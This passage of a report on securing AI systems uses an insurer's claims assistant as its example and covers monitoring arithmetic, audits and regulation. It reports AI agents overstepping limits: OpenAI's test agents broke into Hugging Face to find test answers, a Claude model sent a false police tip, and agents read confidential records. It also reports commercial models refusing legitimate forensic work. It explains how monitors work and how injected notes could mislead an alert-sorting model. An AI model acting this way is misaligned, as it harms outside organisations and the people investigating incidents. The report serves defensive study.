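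| Identities | The verified customer and the key the assistant used | Who asked, and with whose permissions? |

The software should save the text exactly as the model received it, because white writing on a white invoice won't show up in a screenshot. It should also give every claim a number that appears in all five kinds of record. If a claims handler finds a false price list in the retrieval store, the insurer can then use document numbers to look up every reply that drew on it, instead of having somebody reread months of correspondence.

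The log has to be somewhere the assistant's own key can't alter it. Otherwise an intruder who steals the key can delete the evidence.

Many organisations don't have records like these, because detailed logging is often off by default and few of them monitor the accounts and keys their AI systems use. When employees use private chatbot accounts, their employer has no log of the conversations. In April 2026 CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity agency, urged smaller firms in particular to keep detailed logs and monitor their networks continuously, according to The Free Press Journal.

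### How software reads the records

Nobody can read every log entry, so programs check most of them. The simplest programs apply a fixed rule, such as flagging a fifth refund to the same bank account in a month. Staff can see at once why a rule raised an alert, but a fraudster who learns the rule can avoid an alert by stopping at four refunds.

A classifier is a model trained on examples of attacks and harmless requests. It can recognise wording that no rule covers, but attackers who adapt to it can often get past it, as Nasr and colleagues found with filters for prompt injection. An anomaly detector learns what is normal and flags departures from it, so it needs no examples of attacks. It could flag a key that usually looks up one policy per email and suddenly looks up 400, but it will also flag harmless surges, such as a rise in claims on the Monday after a storm.

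Attacks carried out by AI agents have some typical signs. In *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a ransomware case and recommends looking for bursts of requests, many parallel logins, and rapid switching between refused and accepted requests. An agent produces these patterns because it tries many things at once and moves on as soon as one works.

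Another sign is sudden use of a company's AI models by an unexpected account. In the case Unit 42 investigated, the attacker used stolen keys to take over the victim's AI service. This can hide the attacker's traffic among normal requests, and the victim pays for the attacker's usage. An insurer that watched only its customers' emails could miss this, because the attacker would query the model directly.

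Often no single event in an attack looks wrong. Vectra AI's *What the Hugging Face Incident Teaches Us About Behavioral Detection* points out that a program requesting a login token or an administrator starting a powerful process may be legitimate. Detecting an attack therefore depends on knowing who acted, whether they usually do so, and what happened before and after. Vectra sells this kind of detection, but the argument also applies to the claims assistant, where a thief could change a customer's email address and then ask for a claim summary.

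### Why most alerts are false

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary use, so even an accurate monitor is hard to work with. Suppose the company that supplies the insurer's model handles a million requests a day, 20 of them hostile. Its classifier catches 95% of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

- Of the 20 hostile requests, it flags 19.
- Of the 999,980 harmless requests, it flags about 1,000.
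- Staff therefore receive about 1,019 alerts a day, and 1.9% of them are real.

If each alert takes five minutes to check, the day's alerts take 85 hours, a full shift for about 11 people, even though 98% of the alerts are false alarms.

Improving the catch rate barely helps, because a classifier that caught all 20 attacks would add only one real alert to the 1,019. Reducing false alarms helps much more, and one way to do that is to combine the classifier with a second signal based on different evidence.

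Suppose the classifier reads only the text of each request, while an anomaly detector looks only at the tool calls that follow. The detector is fairly crude. It catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, so on its own it would raise 10,000 false alarms a day. If the company alerts staff only when both monitors flag the same request, the numbers change:

- Hostile requests that both flag: 20 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 17.1
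- Harmless requests that both flag: 999,980 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10.0

Staff now receive about 27 alerts a day, 63% of them real, and can check them all in a little over two hours.

| Monitoring | Real alerts per day | False alerts per day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 19 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Classifier that catches every attack | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Classifier with a tenth of the false alarms | 19 | 100 | 16% |
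| Both monitors, with unrelated mistakes | 17 | 10 | 63% |
| Both monitors, with partly shared mistakes | 17 | 200 | 8% |

The last row assumes that the monitors tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a developer testing a new product might send strange text that also leads to strange tool calls. If a fifth of the classifier's false alarms also set off the detector, 200 remain. Two classifiers that read the same email would probably overlap at least that much, so buying a second one is a poor substitute for monitoring tool calls or payments.

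Requiring both signals also means missing about three attacks a day instead of one. But the company can still use the other alerts. It can wake someone at night when both monitors flag a request, and have staff review single-monitor alerts during working hours. It can also group alerts by sender. If one attacker sent all 20 hostile requests, staff need to recognise only one of them to find the rest.

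Serious incidents can be far rarer than 20 in a million. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's search of its models' session records, which found four incidents. In tests of hacking ability, Claude had attacked real systems after being wrongly told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A monitor with a 0.1% false alarm rate would have flagged about 481,000 of the transcripts. All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, so knowing which tests to suspect would have narrowed the search considerably. Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to hide what it had done, which must have made the search easier.

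### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure, the machines that run its live service. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did not identify who was responsible, because the company didn't know. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking ability internally with some of their usual safeguards switched off. They searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers to the test.

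Both companies had monitoring and alerts. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report, and the counts of actions from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Saturday 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity. On-call staff trace it to the test and let the test continue |
| Sunday 5 July | A second alert leads OpenAI's staff to a compromised internal service, which they take offline. Hacking tests resume two days later |
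| Thursday 9 July | The first of about 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later reconstructs |
| Saturday 11 July | The agents reach Hugging Face's production systems. This is the busiest day, with 7,677 actions |
| Monday 13 July | The last recorded action, after Hugging Face's security team cuts off network access |
| Thursday 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| Friday 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data was affected |
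| Sunday 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to related activity on its own systems |
| Monday 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI makes the link |

Hugging Face's monitoring collects signals from its servers and security tools, and a language model separates the suspicious ones from the routine ones. The AI-based monitoring worked in that it flagged the intrusion by connecting several signals, none of which revealed it alone, much like the two monitors in the example above.

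The alert's priority was too low to page the on-call team, according to the security company Miggo. Noze gives a slightly different account, in which nobody connected the signals during the attack. Miggo's version seems more likely, because Hugging Face says that connecting the signals exposed the intrusion.

It is less clear why the priority was too low. Miggo's interpretation, which is plausible, is that real alerts are hard to tell from false ones. If a system paged staff for every odd combination of events, they would soon ignore the pages. The timing can't have helped either, since the agents reached the production systems on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

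Paging staff earlier could have made a real difference. About 5,000 of the 17,600 actions took place on the Sunday and Monday, and according to noze's summary, data was copied out of the company on the Monday. Still, Hugging Face stopped the agents about two days after they reached its production systems and found no tampering with public models or datasets.

The volume of activity made it hard to work out afterwards what had happened. Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's description of a successful route hidden among thousands of failed ones. Hugging Face's investigators used AI agents to go through the records and rebuild the timeline in hours instead of the usual days.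 They first had to decode much of the material. According to noze, a plain text search found only a quarter of the stolen credentials because the attacking agents had scrambled the data they sent.

### Why keep an open-weight model for investigations?

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, including Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but Forlini reports that the models refused much of the work. The investigators had to submit thousands of real attack commands and ask what each one did, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish these requests from those of someone preparing an attack.

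The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so no outside provider can block a request. Running it locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside Hugging Face. For both reasons, the company now advises others to choose and test such a model before they need one. It adds that this isn't an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

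For the insurer, the second reason may be the stronger one, because its logs are full of customers' vet bills and bank details. But GLM-5.2 needs expensive hardware, and a company that has an incident once in five years may not want to maintain a model for it. It could instead sign a contract, before any incident, with an incident response firm that has the model ready. Either way, someone should test the model on a practice case first, because an open-weight model can misread a log as easily as a commercial one.

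### Why did OpenAI take longer?

OpenAI had earlier warnings than Hugging Face did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had noticed agents on the internet without permission about a month before the alert of 27 June. After the alert, responders found that the agents were using an internal service as an improvised message board, but the on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not appreciate the message board's significance. It accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

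The purpose of the test probably contributed to this. When a company asks its models to hack things, an alert about hacking has an obvious innocent explanation. An alert is informative only if staff know what the test should look like, including which machines the agents may contact. Contact with any other machine is then suspicious, however much hacking the test involves.

OpenAI also argues that its product guardrails would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. It had run the test without them to measure what the models could do. This is a reasonable way to measure ability, but it meant that the most capable attackers inside the company had the least supervision. The test required OpenAI to stop the safeguards from blocking the agents' actions, but the company could still have used a monitor that only watched and raised alarms.

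On 19 July, OpenAI still didn't know that it had found Hugging Face's intruder. The next day its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company to have them replaced. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked them, which is how OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident, each with part of the evidence. If OpenAI had searched its own records for contact with Hugging Face as soon as it read the announcement of 16 July, it might have found the connection several days earlier.

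### When only the AI company can see the problem

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, though no attack had taken place. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

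The police system marked the tip as spam. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The delay was 81 days, closer to three months, counting from the day the model sent the tip.

AI agents routinely fill in web forms, so an anomaly detector might well have ignored this case, where the harm came from the form's purpose. A simple rule against pressing "submit" while practising on live websites would have worked better, and the model could still have read pages and filled in fields. The claims assistant could also fail in a way that is hard to notice, for example by reporting an honest customer to a fraud register. The register's staff would have no reason to doubt the report, and the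 customer might find out only when another insurer turned them down.

In October 2026 CERT-In issued a critical advisory about AI agents that had got into Indian organisations' systems. AI companies were testing some of these agents, which went beyond their assigned tasks and read confidential business records. The New Indian Express's *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) reports that none of the affected organisations noticed until the AI company told them. Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) says that "most" of the targeted companies were unaware, possibly because it also counts the criminal attacks that the advisory describes.

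The finding that none of the organisations noticed may overstate the problem. AI companies found these incidents by reviewing their own records, and an organisation that had caught an agent itself might have appeared in a different category or not at all. The advisory's explanation is still worrying. The agents used credentials that the organisations had left exposed in places such as public code, and a login with a valid key looks legitimate. To notice the misuse, an organisation would have had to know where each key is normally used and what for.

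The advisory also describes a campaign in which criminals used freely available AI hacking tools to make money. The time from first access to final damage fell from days to a few hours. Victims who fixed only some of their weaknesses were attacked again within days, on a larger scale.

### Does automated defence reduce the damage?

The most widely quoted evidence for automated defence comes from IBM's annual breach study. In the 2026 edition, the roughly 36% of organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security had breaches that cost $1.93 million less on average and took 65 fewer days to find and contain. The average breach in the whole sample took 247 days.

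(The figures don't fit together perfectly. IBM also puts the cost of a breach at $1,100 an hour, and at that rate $4.99 million would cover only 189 days. Perhaps IBM divided by the time before discovery and left out the time needed for containment.)

IBM describes the $1.93 million as a saving, but the study shows only a correlation between automation and lower breach costs. Companies that can afford extensive automation can probably also afford more security staff and better backups, which would lower the cost of a breach even without the automation. They may also have bought the automation as part of a general overhaul of their systems. IBM sells security automation, so it has an interest in crediting the automation for the difference.

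Better detection can also lower the average reported cost of a breach without reducing losses. Suppose two groups of companies each have ten large breaches that cost $6 million each and ten small ones that cost $1 million each. The group without automation notices only the large breaches, so it reports an average of $6 million. The group with automation notices all 20 and reports an average of $3.5 million. Automation seems to save $2.5 million per breach, although both groups lost the same amount.

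Hugging Face's experience is still good evidence that automated defence can find an intrusion among thousands of events and speed up the investigation. Estimating the benefit fairly would require something like staging the same attack at similar companies with and without automated defences.

The bigger doubt is whether a 65-day reduction matters against attacks that finish in hours. In Unit 42's ransomware case, the attacker took less than ten hours to do what would normally take human operators about two weeks. The attacker said during ransom negotiations that AI had done the work, and investigators found files and scripts consistent with that claim. A person still set the goals and made the important decisions.

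Unit 42 found signs that the attacker had several AI models working in parallel, which probably explains part of the attack's speed. One agent mapped the company's systems while others searched its code for passwords. Within the ten hours, the attacker had administrator credentials and the keys to the company's cloud AI service. The attacker also had an agent write an 80-page report on the company's security, describing dozens of weaknesses the attack had exploited.

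BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* cites a Unit 42 review of more than 750 incidents in 2025, which found that the time attackers needed to steal data fell from 285 minutes to 72. The 72-minute figure seems to describe only the fastest attacks.

If a thief copies the insurer's policy records on a Friday night, finding the breach after 182 days instead of 247 lets the insurer fix the weakness and warn customers about two months sooner, but it doesn't undo the theft. Interrupting a ten-hour attack requires a response within a few hours, even at night. Few organisations the insurer's size have someone watching alerts at 3 a.m., so the first response has to be automatic.

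IBM found that half of breached organisations use AI agents to hunt for, respond to or contain threats, but only 18% use them to find and manage weaknesses before an attack. CERT-In's advisory suggests that this preventive use deserves more attention, since all the agent-driven incidents CERT-In had observed stemmed from ordinary lapses such as exposed keys.

### Which responses can run without a person?

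The easiest responses to automate are those that prevent a lot of harm, do little damage if the alarm is false, and are simple to undo.

| Response at the insurer | Cost of a false alarm | Run automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one refund for a person to check | One customer waits | Yes |
| Pause the refund function | Every refund waits for staff | Yes, if two independent signals agree |
| Revoke the assistant's key to the policy database | The assistant can't discuss claims until staff issue a new key | Yes, if someone uses the key from an unknown machine |
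| Disconnect the inference server from the network | The whole service stops | At night, while also paging someone |
| Wipe the server and rebuild it | Evidence may disappear | No |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated defence used in the company's own tests. A classifier checks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Automatic blocking is sensible here because a false alarm interrupts only one test. The classifier might not have stopped the false police tip, because that model was supposed to be on live websites.

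Defenders may have to take several steps at once. The attacker Unit 42 described had set up multiple ways back in, so revoking one key would have done little to keep them out. Unit 42 therefore recommends a prepared procedure that revokes credentials, ends login sessions, freezes the software release system and isolates cloud accounts at the same time. The repeat attacks in India support this recommendation.

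Some automated defences can work without recognising an attack. Unit 42's attacker also tried to plant backdoors in the files that configure the victim's cloud systems, but existing restrictions on changing those files prevented it. The insurer's daily limit on refunds works the same way.

### Wrongful shutdowns and deceived defenders

When responses are automatic, false alarms disrupt innocent users. If the model supplier in the earlier example suspended the account behind every classifier alert, it would lock out about 1,000 innocent users a day to stop 19 attacks. Requiring both signals before suspending an account would reduce the number of innocent users locked out to about ten a day, which might be tolerable if they could get their accounts back quickly. For single-signal alerts, the supplier could ask users to log in again, which would annoy about 1,000 people a day without locking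 them out.

An attacker could also trigger an automated defence on purpose. Suppose the insurer's system pauses all refunds whenever it detects a wave of suspicious emails. Anyone with a grudge could then stop refunds on the Monday after a storm by sending a few hundred such emails. It would be safer to block the suspicious senders first and pause all refunds only if money is going to the wrong accounts.

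Another problem with AI-based defences is that they read text that attackers wrote. A language model that sorts the insurer's alerts will process the same malicious email as the claims assistant, and the email could include a note aimed at that model, such as a claim that the security team has already checked the message. If the note misleads the model, it will rank the attack as low priority and nobody will investigate. Attackers can also waste investigators' time with decoy activity, which Hugging Face had to separate from the real damage in its analysis.

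The two-model arrangement from the threat model also offers some protection here. The monitor that reads the email should have no tools and return only a score. At least one other signal should depend on facts the sender can't write, such as how much money left the account and where it went.

A defending agent can also go wrong without any deception. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, accepts that defenders will need AI agents but warns that these may act outside their expected limits. OpenAI's agents did that in July while pursuing a task their developers had set. A response agent usually needs powerful permissions because it has to disconnect machines and revoke other programs' access. An intruder who took control of it would have those permissions too.

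The insurer can limit this by letting the agent choose from a short list of actions, without access to the keys needed to carry them out. The agent might hold refunds, pause the refund function or revoke the assistant's key. Conventional software would then carry out its choice and page a manager. An attacker who completely fooled the agent could at worst make it ignore the attack or leave customers waiting for refunds until the manager turned the function back on.

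## How can customers and regulators tell whether an AI system is secure?

A customer who emails a vet bill to the insurer can't see the insurer's access rules or logs, or find out whether anyone reads its alerts at night. Regulators can demand to see these, but usually do so only after something has gone wrong. Everyone else has to rely on certificates, test reports and the companies' own statements. Several companies often contribute to the same system, and they don't always agree on which of them should have protected it.

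### Who is responsible for an app that AI wrote?

The best-documented disagreement is over CVE-2025-48757, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. It began in March 2025, when Matt Palmer, an employee of the app builder Replit, found that he could read the email addresses of about 500 users of a site called Linkable by editing one of the site's requests. Linkable turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages and was made with Lovable, a rival of Replit.

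Palmer and a colleague then tested the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's own showcase. Palmer (2025) reports in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that 170 of them (10.3%) had databases that gave strangers too much access, and some exposed payment details or secret keys. He emailed Lovable on 21 March. Lovable confirmed receipt but, by his account, never replied. On 14 April another engineer found the same weakness and posted about it, and Palmer gave Lovable 45 days before he would publish. The CVE entry appeared on 29 May.

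The official record, NVD's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), describes row-level security so weak that strangers could read or change any table in sites that Lovable generated. The record is labelled "disputed" because Lovable holds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data. The label means that the supplier disagrees, and doesn't settle who is right. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a copy kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and still included the dispute after an update in April 2026.

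Lovable has a reasonable case. Only an app's owner knows which records strangers are supposed to read, and software can't always work it out. The databases in question were also Supabase's. Albergotti (2025) points out in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* that since the early days of the web, liability for security has fallen on online services rather than on the tools people used to build them.

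But unlike ordinary tools, Lovable's AI wrote the access rules, or left them out, for customers who often couldn't read them. In April 2025, Lovable also told users that a site built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", although it suggested a human review for sensitive data. Albergotti objects less to the flaw than to Lovable promising security while leaving customers to provide it.

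Linkable is Palmer's best evidence because a Lovable employee maintained it and still got the access rules wrong. A claims handler would have been unlikely to get them right. When Palmer tested Linkable again in late May, two months after his warning, the rules worked for logged-in visitors, but he could read everything once he removed the login token from his request. He could also add a record for himself, marked as paid, without paying.

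Both Palmer and the most prominent critic, Replit's chief executive Amjad Masad, worked for a competitor of Lovable. Masad argued that a tool that makes it easy to launch an app should also make it hard to expose data by accident. He later replied to Red Access that public apps are expected to be reachable, which is compatible with his earlier argument but close to Lovable's position. Still, in the CVE record, Lovable disputes who is responsible and doesn't deny that rules were missing.

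It seems fairest to hold the owner responsible for deciding what should be public, and the builder responsible for rules that don't carry out that decision. If a claims handler asked for a page where customers see their own claims, and the AI produced one that sends everyone all the claims, the handler made no mistake they could have recognised.

Customers had no part in causing the flaw that Lovable fixed in April 2026. According to Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026), a change to its systems in February had once again let any Lovable user with a project link see the chat histories and source code of public projects. Private projects were unaffected. Researchers began reporting the problem on 22 February through HackerOne, a company that handles such reports for its clients. HackerOne's staff closed the reports because outdated documentation from Lovable described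 the access as intentional. Lovable fixed the flaw within two hours of a researcher going public on 20 April, 57 days after the first report.

### What Lovable checks now

Lovable added a security scan in April 2025, but Palmer found that it only checked whether a table had any access rule, so a rule that let everybody in would have passed. On 1 June 2026, Lovable introduced a scan that starts automatically before an app goes live and takes 10 to 15 seconds (Lovable, 2026, *How Lovable protects your apps automatically*). Lovable's current documentation describes automatic checks of the database and outside code packages, and advanced checks that read the whole app.

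| Mistake in the claims handler's page | Which check should find it? |
|---|---|
| The claims table has no row-level rules | Automatic |
| A rule lets everyone read the claims | Automatic |
| Any logged-in user can carry out a manager's actions | Advanced, which normally runs on request or on a schedule |
| The handler marks a table as public without realising what is in it | Perhaps neither, because the software doesn't know what the handler meant |

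A Lovable user who gets a critical warning can fix the problem or publish anyway. An administrator can block publishing until the problem is fixed, and according to Lovable's documentation, this block is on by default in new workspaces for large "Enterprise" customers. Everyone else has to find the setting and turn it on. Smaller customers need the default more, since a large company is more likely to employ someone who understands the warning.

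The checks also do little for apps that are already online and that nobody updates. It isn't clear yet how much they help new ones. Crissy Field's November study found that about a fifth of the Lovable projects it examined sent email addresses to strangers, but according to Cornelißen, it drew on web pages archived between December 2025 and September 2026, a period that includes the months before and after the launch. Lovable now does much of the work its critics wanted it to do, but it has not taken on the responsibility.

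### What does each kind of evidence prove?

Suppose a customer asks the insurer to show that its claims assistant is secure. The insurer could send several kinds of document, each useful for answering a different question.

| Evidence | What it can show | What the customer still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II report | An auditor found that a company's chosen controls worked over a period of months | Whether the claims page has the right access rules |
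| ISO 27001 certificate | The company has an audited process for managing security risks | Whether the assistant is within the part of the business that the auditor examined |
| Penetration test | Testers tried certain attacks on one version of the system | How other attacks, or the next version, would turn out |
| Published safety framework | What the developer has undertaken to do | Whether it does it |
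| Hardware attestation | Which software a machine is running | Whether that software has a flaw |
| No entry in an incident database | Nobody has reported a problem there | Whether anyone looked |

Security certificates cause the most confusion when one company builds on another's platform. Lovable's security page lists a SOC 2 Type II report, an ISO 27001 certificate and AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, with Schellman as the auditor. AIUC-1 includes quarterly attacks by an outside team, so it involves more testing than a document review. All three cover Lovable's company and platform, so a claims page that an insurer's employee built with Lovable could leak every record without affecting any of them.

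An audit is also only as reliable as the auditor. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused the compliance company Delve of inventing evidence for its clients' SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits and of writing the conclusions for auditors who simply approved them (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). Delve's chief executive called the allegations "falsified", according to Infinity Compliance. The company said its reports were similar because they used standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

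Even the list of Delve's clients is in doubt. Inc. names Lovable among the clients that announced they were leaving, but Infinity Compliance reports that Lovable says it is not a customer. Both could be true if Lovable had already left. Neither account shows anything wrong with Lovable's present certificates. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if a certificate turns out to be flawed, the company that relied on it may be the one liable. The insurer should therefore ask a supplier for the full audit report, which names the auditor and describes the audit's scope, instead of accepting a logo on a web page.

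Penetration testers attack a system as a criminal might, so the flaws they find are usually real. A clean report is weaker evidence, because testers can miss flaws. Suppose 40 of 100 similar apps have a serious flaw and a tester finds it 70% of the time. The tester would catch 28 of the flawed apps and give clean reports to the other 72 apps, of which 12, or one in six, would be flawed. No penetration test can prove that an app is secure, though Lovable's security page advertises AI penetration testing with a report "proving your app is secure".

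Published frameworks and attestation are less useful to the insurer's customers. A frontier developer's safety framework mostly covers catastrophic misuse and the theft of its most powerful models, not whether outsiders can read an insurer's logs. Attestation helps only someone who knows which software should be running. The insurer knows this for its own program on a rented machine, but a customer would need the insurer to publish the program and someone competent to review it.

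Incident databases help people learn what can go wrong, but they are a poor basis for judging a particular company. The OECD entry on Lovable's April 2026 flaw is an AI-generated summary, labelled as not the organisation's official view. It lists customer records among the exposed data, whereas Lovable's account, published two days after the date of the entry, mentions only chat histories and source code, though these could well have contained customer records. Another OECD entry, *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security* (2026), gives the number of exposed apps as "over 5,000", while Red Access reported "about 5,000". Anyone using such a database as evidence should check the original report.

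### Can companies check their own suppliers?

The insurer is also a customer, and many people in its position say they can't verify much. In McCormack and colleagues' interview study, ten of the 15 professionals described having to place "blind faith" in other companies' compliance. The ten included four of the six participants who worked in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity, so the view wasn't limited to people without the technical knowledge to check.

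One participant could test their own company's security but not that of the data centres it used. Even after visiting a data centre and examining the systems, they would have to take its security on trust, so they couldn't give their clients a firm assurance. The insurer would have the same difficulty with the company that supplies its model.

Several participants distrusted the audits. Staff bonuses sometimes depended on getting a certificate, and some auditors discussed their findings with the company before writing anything official. Two participants said auditors faced financial pressure to approve their clients. Another called ISO 27001 a "point-in-time" standard that doesn't suit AI. That criticism is a little harsh, since auditors normally return every year, but a model supplier can release several new versions between visits.

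The researchers didn't check whether the suppliers were insecure. The study shows how little these buyers could find out, which is a problem even if every supplier had good security. The insurer could use its contract to require its supplier to report incidents within a day, hand over test results for each new version and let an independent tester examine the service. A large insurer might get those terms from a small supplier, but probably not from one of the biggest AI companies.

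### Breach notification under the GDPR

Most of the leaked databases fall under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data in any kind of system, not just AI. The UK has kept nearly the same rules. Under Article 33, the organisation that decides how the data is used must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Cornelißen notes that an open app from which anyone could retrieve personal data may well count as a breach.

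If a researcher tells the insurer about an open claims table at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the insurer has until 5 p.m. on Monday to notify the regulator. If the risk to customers is high, it must also tell them, though Article 34 of the GDPR makes an exception for data made unreadable by encryption. The open table would not qualify for that exception, though an encrypted backup disk might.

The 72 hours start only when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, so the deadline doesn't speed up detection. Article 32 partly makes up for this by requiring security appropriate to the risk. An insurer that never looked at its logs could violate that duty long before it discovered a breach.

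The GDPR is also relevant to the dispute over Lovable. An app's owner normally decides what personal data to collect and why, so the owner must notify the regulator of a breach, much as Lovable says. But a company that hosts the data for the owner has its own security duties and must tell the owner about any breach it discovers. An app-building service that also runs the database therefore can't pass all of the responsibility to its customers.

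All of this applies whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) says that in September 2026 Spain's data protection agency was investigating a reported breach in which an AI agent had allegedly logged in, found a weakness and reached personal data.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or identify people by their faces. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) lists these duties, which range from risk management and record-keeping to human oversight. Article 15, which covers cybersecurity, requires protection against outsiders who try to alter how a system behaves, including through poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool the model.

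A company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model is responsible for the whole system, but it needs technical information from the model's supplier to meet that responsibility. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff, warn that this information may be missing, particularly for closed models. McCormack's participants made much the same complaint, but in this case the buyer has a legal duty to produce the evidence.

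These duties are not in force yet. An amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives both new dates.

The claims assistant probably wouldn't be high-risk even then. The Act's list includes insurance, but only the assessment of risks and setting of prices for people's life and health cover. Approving a refund for a dog's operation is neither. (Insurers in the EU do have to follow separate rules on the resilience of their computer systems, with or without AI.)

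Another part of the Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. This could help prevent the theft of a supplier's weights, but not of the copy that the insurer has fine-tuned and put on its own server.

### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of the largest "frontier" models. The dates and main duties below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for the Illinois audits, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

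| Law | Main duties for large frontier developers | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 | From the start of 2027 |

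The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and California's fullest duties start at the same figure. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, a small sum for a company that size.

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the developer protects the weights of unreleased models. But the developer must report only a narrow set of incidents, mainly those that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. Stolen weights count only if somebody is hurt as a result. If a frontier developer left a million private conversations in an open database, its duty to report that would come from privacy law, not SB 53.

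The Illinois audits come closest to what McCormack's interviewees were asking for, because someone outside the company will do the checking. But an auditor who only checks whether a developer follows its own framework can't object that the framework is too weak. If the developer also chooses and pays the auditor, the conflict of interest that worried those interviewees will remain.

### Which exposures fall outside these laws?

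Most of the failures researchers have found involve companies far too small for the frontier laws to cover, or systems that the AI Act doesn't treat as high-risk.

| Exposure | Does one of these laws apply? |
|---|---|
| An AI-built app shows customers' records to strangers | The GDPR, if the app falls within its territorial scope. The frontier laws don't |
| An AI service leaves its chat logs open | The GDPR, on the same condition |
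| An Ollama server is open to anyone but holds no personal data | Probably none |
| Hidden text in an invoice triggers undeserved refunds | Probably none, unless the attacker also reaches or alters personal data |
| A thief copies the insurer's fine-tuned weights | The GDPR, if someone could extract customers' details from them |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | The GDPR for any personal data, and perhaps a frontier law, depending on how it defines an incident |

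The open Ollama server is the clearest gap in the reporting rules, because nobody has to tell a regulator about it, no matter what strangers do with it. A rule about the software's default settings would be easier to defend than a law requiring every hobbyist to report an open port, which would be absurd.

### Voluntary guidance

Organisations that no AI law covers can still follow plenty of published guidance. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued *AI Data Security* with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It advises organisations to record where their training data came from, sign and encrypt it, and watch for poisoned data. Following this advice would give the insurer a much better chance of noticing a batch of doctored claims before training on them.

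NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile extends the general framework that many security teams already use to cover AI, both as something to protect and as a tool for attackers and defenders. EN 304 223, a 2026 standard from the European standards body ETSI, is closer to a checklist. It sets baseline security requirements for AI systems from design to retirement, grouped under 13 principles. A buyer could write those requirements into a contract and ask the supplier for evidence on each, which is harder with general advice.

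There seems to be no published count of the organisations that follow any of the three documents. A supplier can say it is "aligned" with one without anyone having checked. Lovable's AIUC-1 certificate is better evidence of adoption, but only for one company and a different standard. Lovable says it is the first AI coding platform to get one. Buyers would learn more from a survey of which requirements companies have met, with inspections of a random few, than from another set of principles.

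### Can a court hold an AI company liable?

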